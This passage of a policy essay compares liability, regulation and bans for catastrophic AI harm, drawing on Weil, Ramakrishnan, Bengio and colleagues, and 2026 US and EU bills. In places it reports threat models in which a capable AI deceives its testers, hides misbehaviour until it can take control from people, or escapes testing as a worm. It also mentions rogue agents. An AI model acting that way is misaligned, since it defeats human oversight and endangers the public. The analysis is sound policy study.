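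In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and each further $10 of care reduces the probability of an accident by 63%. With regulation alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care. The table shows the results for companies with different assets and different chances of being sued.

| Assets and chance of being sued | Better policy if only one is available | Best standard when companies are also liable |
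|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, using both policies is better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard because liability makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. In the last case, liability alone would lead even the most dangerous company to spend only about $80 on care, so it adds nothing and every company spends exactly what the regulation requires.

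The $100 billion developer facing a $1 trillion harm is in a similar position. Liability leads it to spend $461 million on care, so if a regulator requires the efficient $691 million, the threat of damages adds no care against that catastrophe. Liability still encourages care against smaller accidents that the developer could pay for, and it gives victims some compensation.

Shavell points out that liability also gives victims a reason to report injuries and supply evidence, because they can collect damages. If AI law relied only on bans, the victims of small accidents would have less reason to help investigators discover that a system was dangerous. Regulators could also learn from lawsuits over such accidents where to tighten a rule.

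The main argument against using both safety standards and lawsuits is that lawsuits can discourage useful activity. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) consider courts that make mistakes, so companies can't predict whether they will have to pay. This uncertainty may prevent worthwhile projects that benefit society more than they benefit the company. They argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes reduce a company's penalties and sometimes protect it from liability completely.

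That argument is strongest for a system with large public benefits and well-understood risks, such as a medical tool that a regulator has tested thoroughly. It is weaker for the most advanced AI systems, because regulators don't yet know enough to list every precaution a developer should take, and full protection would remove the developer's financial reason to take precautions not on the list.

Liability alone can be enough when courts can identify the injurer and collect the money. For the $100 billion developer, that means harms of up to $100 billion under strict liability, or about $270 billion under a well-set negligence standard. For larger harms, the developer needs another reason to be careful. A fee suits risks that the government can estimate and the developer can afford to pay for. Required precautions suit risks where experts agree on what works and inspectors can check compliance.

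A ban is the better choice when a catastrophe would be too large to pay for, no known precaution makes the risk acceptable, and the government can recognise the dangerous activity early enough to stop it. Where officials can't tell dangerous training from harmless training, they have to choose between a broad ban that blocks useful systems and a narrow ban that misses some dangerous systems. The broad ban is easier to justify when the harm would be permanent, as with extinction, because the government can relax the ban later.

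## Liability and prohibition in AI policy

Lawmakers could make lawsuits the main control on AI risk, use them to back up regulation, or ban the most dangerous systems. Each approach has serious advocates, who disagree most about harm that no company could pay for.

### Weil's case for liability

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy because developers create risks that other people bear. He accepts that liability isn't always the best way to charge for a risk. A tax works better for carbon dioxide, because economists can estimate the damage from each ton, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He thinks liability suits AI better because the danger that a developer's decisions add is hard to estimate in advance, but when an AI system hurts someone, investigators will often be able to find out who built it.

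With liability, officials also don't need to know which precautions work. Weil expects developers facing full liability to do what any clearly worthwhile rule would require, even without the rule. Rules give companies little reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet. A developer gains by finding one under strict liability, but under negligence it can stop once it has done what is standard.

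Weil would make developers pay for all the harm they cause, and would use punitive damages after near misses to charge them for uninsurable risk. His main prohibition would be on deploying a potentially dangerous system without either insurance or enough capital to self-insure, a requirement he admits is partly regulation. He wants legislatures to write these rules because developers respond to the liability they expect, and court decisions may come too slowly to shape those expectations.

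His argument about information is weaker for excess harm, where a jury has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. The jury would have a real failure to study, but a regulator could study it too.

### Liability beside regulation

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Regulation might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards, or to get a licence before building or releasing the riskiest systems. Victims could still sue developers regulated in this way.

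Van der Merwe and colleagues rely mainly on these advance requirements for harm larger than a developer can pay for. They add that developers might not even pay what they can afford, because judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate".

Critics of relying on liability also worry that it leaves the riskiest decisions to the most optimistic developer. Suppose five developers could each earn $50 million from the same system but would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. Four put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, so their expected loss is $100 million and they hold back. The fifth puts it at 0.01%, so its expected loss is $10 million and it goes ahead. A safety requirement would bind the fifth developer whatever it believed. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, under which the developer would also have to convince a more cautious insurer.

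Van der Merwe and colleagues still see good reasons to keep lawsuits. Companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, and courts can judge each case on its facts when technology has outpaced the rules. A developer that breaks a rule without the regulator noticing may also have to pay damages if someone gets hurt.

Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were appearing and that advance regulation was urgent.

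Where lawsuits remain, he prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because of the judgment-proof problem. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and chooses among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns give the cost of each choice, one counting expected damages and the other expected harm.

| Safety measures | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Total cost to society |
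|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures. If courts treated the advanced measures as reasonable care, it would switch to them, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. Negligence would not encourage it to take the comprehensive measures, at least if it cares only about money, because they cost $200 million and being negligent would cost $60 million. These are Ramakrishnan's own figures, though he suggests that negligence would encourage the comprehensive measures too.

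He also warns that after a first disaster, a developer that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may rush out another risky system in the hope of earning enough to survive.

One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions is to make officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company hadn't hired independent evaluators or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. Ten executives worth $1 billion each could pay only 1% of a $1 trillion harm. But they decide whether to take the risk, and they would lose their own money as well as the company's. Ramakrishnan thinks such laws are worth considering but doubts that they would be enough.

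### The case for a ban

Some researchers think the law should prevent certain AI systems from being built. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, are most concerned about systems that plan over long periods far better than people can. Many such systems would learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If people might withhold the reward, a system that plans well enough has a strong incentive to deceive them or take control from them.

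Bengio and colleagues doubt that testing would reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable system, because it could behave well until it had a good chance of success. They would therefore forbid developers to build such systems and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The rule would apply equally to a start-up and a company with $100 billion, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying for harm afterwards.

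The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

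The condition about public support would let the public refuse a system even if scientists thought it was safe. Liability can't give people that choice, because it only compensates them after someone else has decided to take the risk. But the Statement doesn't explain who would decide whether its conditions had been met.

Weil agrees with part of the case for a ban. He writes that no set of rules could ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable AI systems, short of a global ban on models beyond some level of capability. He concludes that developers should bear the risk, while supporters of a ban conclude that nobody should take it. For harm that no developer can pay for, his conclusion works only if liability for near misses, insurance or something else makes the developer bear the risk before the harm occurs.

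Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban for the United States in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

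Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill's definition of superintelligence may cause problems because AI systems already outperform most people at many tasks, so a court might have to decide whether a product already on sale was illegal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill but that it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

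### The Trump administration and Congress

The Trump administration has preferred to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think liability law would work better than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't specify the penalty for failing to do so.

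Existing law could probably hold some careless developers liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from a badly secured test and damages millions of machines. Victims could plausibly sue the company for negligence. But Eastland found that few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be, or whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent causes harm. Even if courts settled both questions in favour of victims, a developer worth $100 billion couldn't pay for a $1 trillion harm.

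In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026). If easier lawsuits raised the $100 billion developer's estimate of victims' chance of winning after a catastrophe from 50% to 100%, it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. Easier lawsuits alone couldn't reduce the risk further, because the developer would already expect to lose everything if a catastrophe happened.

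A week earlier, several senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Criminal liability could help with harm greater than a company can pay for if it reached executives as well as companies.

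Other senators were discussing a bill that would let the government act before a model's release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge the decision in court. In mid-September the senators hadn't published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

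Anthropic has drafted a similar bill of its own. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the bill would let the government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and let in independent evaluators.

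This is a considerable change from 2024, when Anthropic objected to a California safety bill and, as Weil recounts, preferred "deterrence" to "pre-harm enforcement". But much depends on the word "imminently", since officials might not consider the running example's 0.1% chance of catastrophe imminent. A power to block releases could also come too late if a model escaped while its developer was still testing it.

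Federal law might also remove some protections that states have already adopted. In June, Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft AI bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That could suspend laws such as California's SB 53. The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill would also override state AI laws.

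### Shielding developers from liability

Some bills would reduce developers' liability. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as at least $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met those conditions might therefore have to pay for a $900 million accident but not for a $1 billion one.

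A liability shield takes away even the limited incentive that a judgment-proof developer has to prevent harm. If the shield let a developer worth $100 billion keep its assets as long as it wasn't reckless, the developer would have a financial reason to take only enough care to avoid recklessness.

Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose a broad shield like Section 230, the 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They are more open to protecting companies that comply with good safety rules, though they worry that this could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

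### The European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after concluding that agreement was unlikely. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. These rules would have made lawsuits easier to win, but they wouldn't have required insurance. The Commission would have reviewed later whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed.

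A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. People injured by a defective AI product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. This helps with ordinary injuries but doesn't give the maker any more money to pay for a catastrophe.

The AI Act is the EU's main tool against harm too large for developers to pay for. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it allows the Commission to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, though the maximum fines are small compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

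The table shows how each policy could affect harm that a developer can't pay for. None of these policies has as its main feature compulsory insurance, which academics have discussed at length.

| Policy | Latest known stage | Effect on excess harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on existing US liability law | Administration's position in October 2026 | Little; damages stop at the developer's assets and insurance |
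| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Easier lawsuits face the same limit |
| Senators' civil and criminal liability proposal | Announced September 2026 | Personal liability, if it covers executives |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | No published text in mid-September 2026 | Advance control over release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Presented to lawmakers by October 2026 | Advance control over release |
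| Obernolte and Trahan bill | Draft, June 2026 | Advance duties, but limits on state law |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Unveiled September 2026 | Advance control over development, and prison |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposed in 2026 | Weakens the existing incentive |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Advance duties and power to restrict models |

### How many near misses per catastrophe

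Weil's proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to 10 times that loss if there are 10.

Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect few near misses from the most capable systems, because a system that can deceive its testers may also avoid small accidents that would reveal it. The break-ins of 2026 show that current models misbehave visibly, but they don't show what a much better planner would do. If near misses proved rare, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as governments do for new drugs, which would bring him much closer to his critics.

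### Who can judge whether a system is safe

Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that developers understand their systems better than officials do. Weil sees this as a reason to let developers choose their precautions and make them pay for the results, while Ramakrishnan sees it as a reason to give outsiders the legal power to inspect developers.

Independent inspectors may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the leading AI companies, and he suspects that some still own shares in them. Testers also depend on the companies for access to models. A law that guaranteed access would remove that pressure but not the others. Courts would have the same difficulty finding independent expert witnesses, so this isn't a reason to prefer lawsuits to inspections.

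There may also be nobody, even among the developers, who can judge whether the most advanced systems are safe. Liability would then give a developer a reason to worry but no way to know whether to go ahead, and a developer that couldn't pay for the worst outcome might take the risk. Under the Statement's approach, development would stop until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. That could take a very long time, since researchers as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so strongly.

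### What society would lose

Weil thinks strict liability would discourage a system only when its risks began to rival its benefits. He thinks the government should subsidise a system that has benefits the developer can't charge for.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't stop developers from blocking useful features. Suppose a request for security software earns the developer $1, is worth another $100 to the public, and carries $10 of expected harm from misuse. Answering the request is clearly worthwhile, but under strict liability the developer loses $9, so it refuses. A grant for building the model doesn't change this. A subsidy for that kind of request would, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or that officials could easily run it.

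A ban could sacrifice much more of AI's benefit, because it would remove the whole system. The Statement's supporters expect to keep many of the benefits by allowing AI tools that fall short of superintelligence. But suppose a superintelligent system would save a million lives a year that lesser tools couldn't. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would then save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000.

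People who think the risk is several per cent, and that a year of research would substantially reduce it, will readily accept the delay, while those who put the risk at one in a million will see it as a terrible waste of lives. The comparison also assumes that nobody builds the system elsewhere in the meantime. A national ban could fail if someone did, and Weil acknowledges that strict liability could also drive development abroad. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's court judgments, while the Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.
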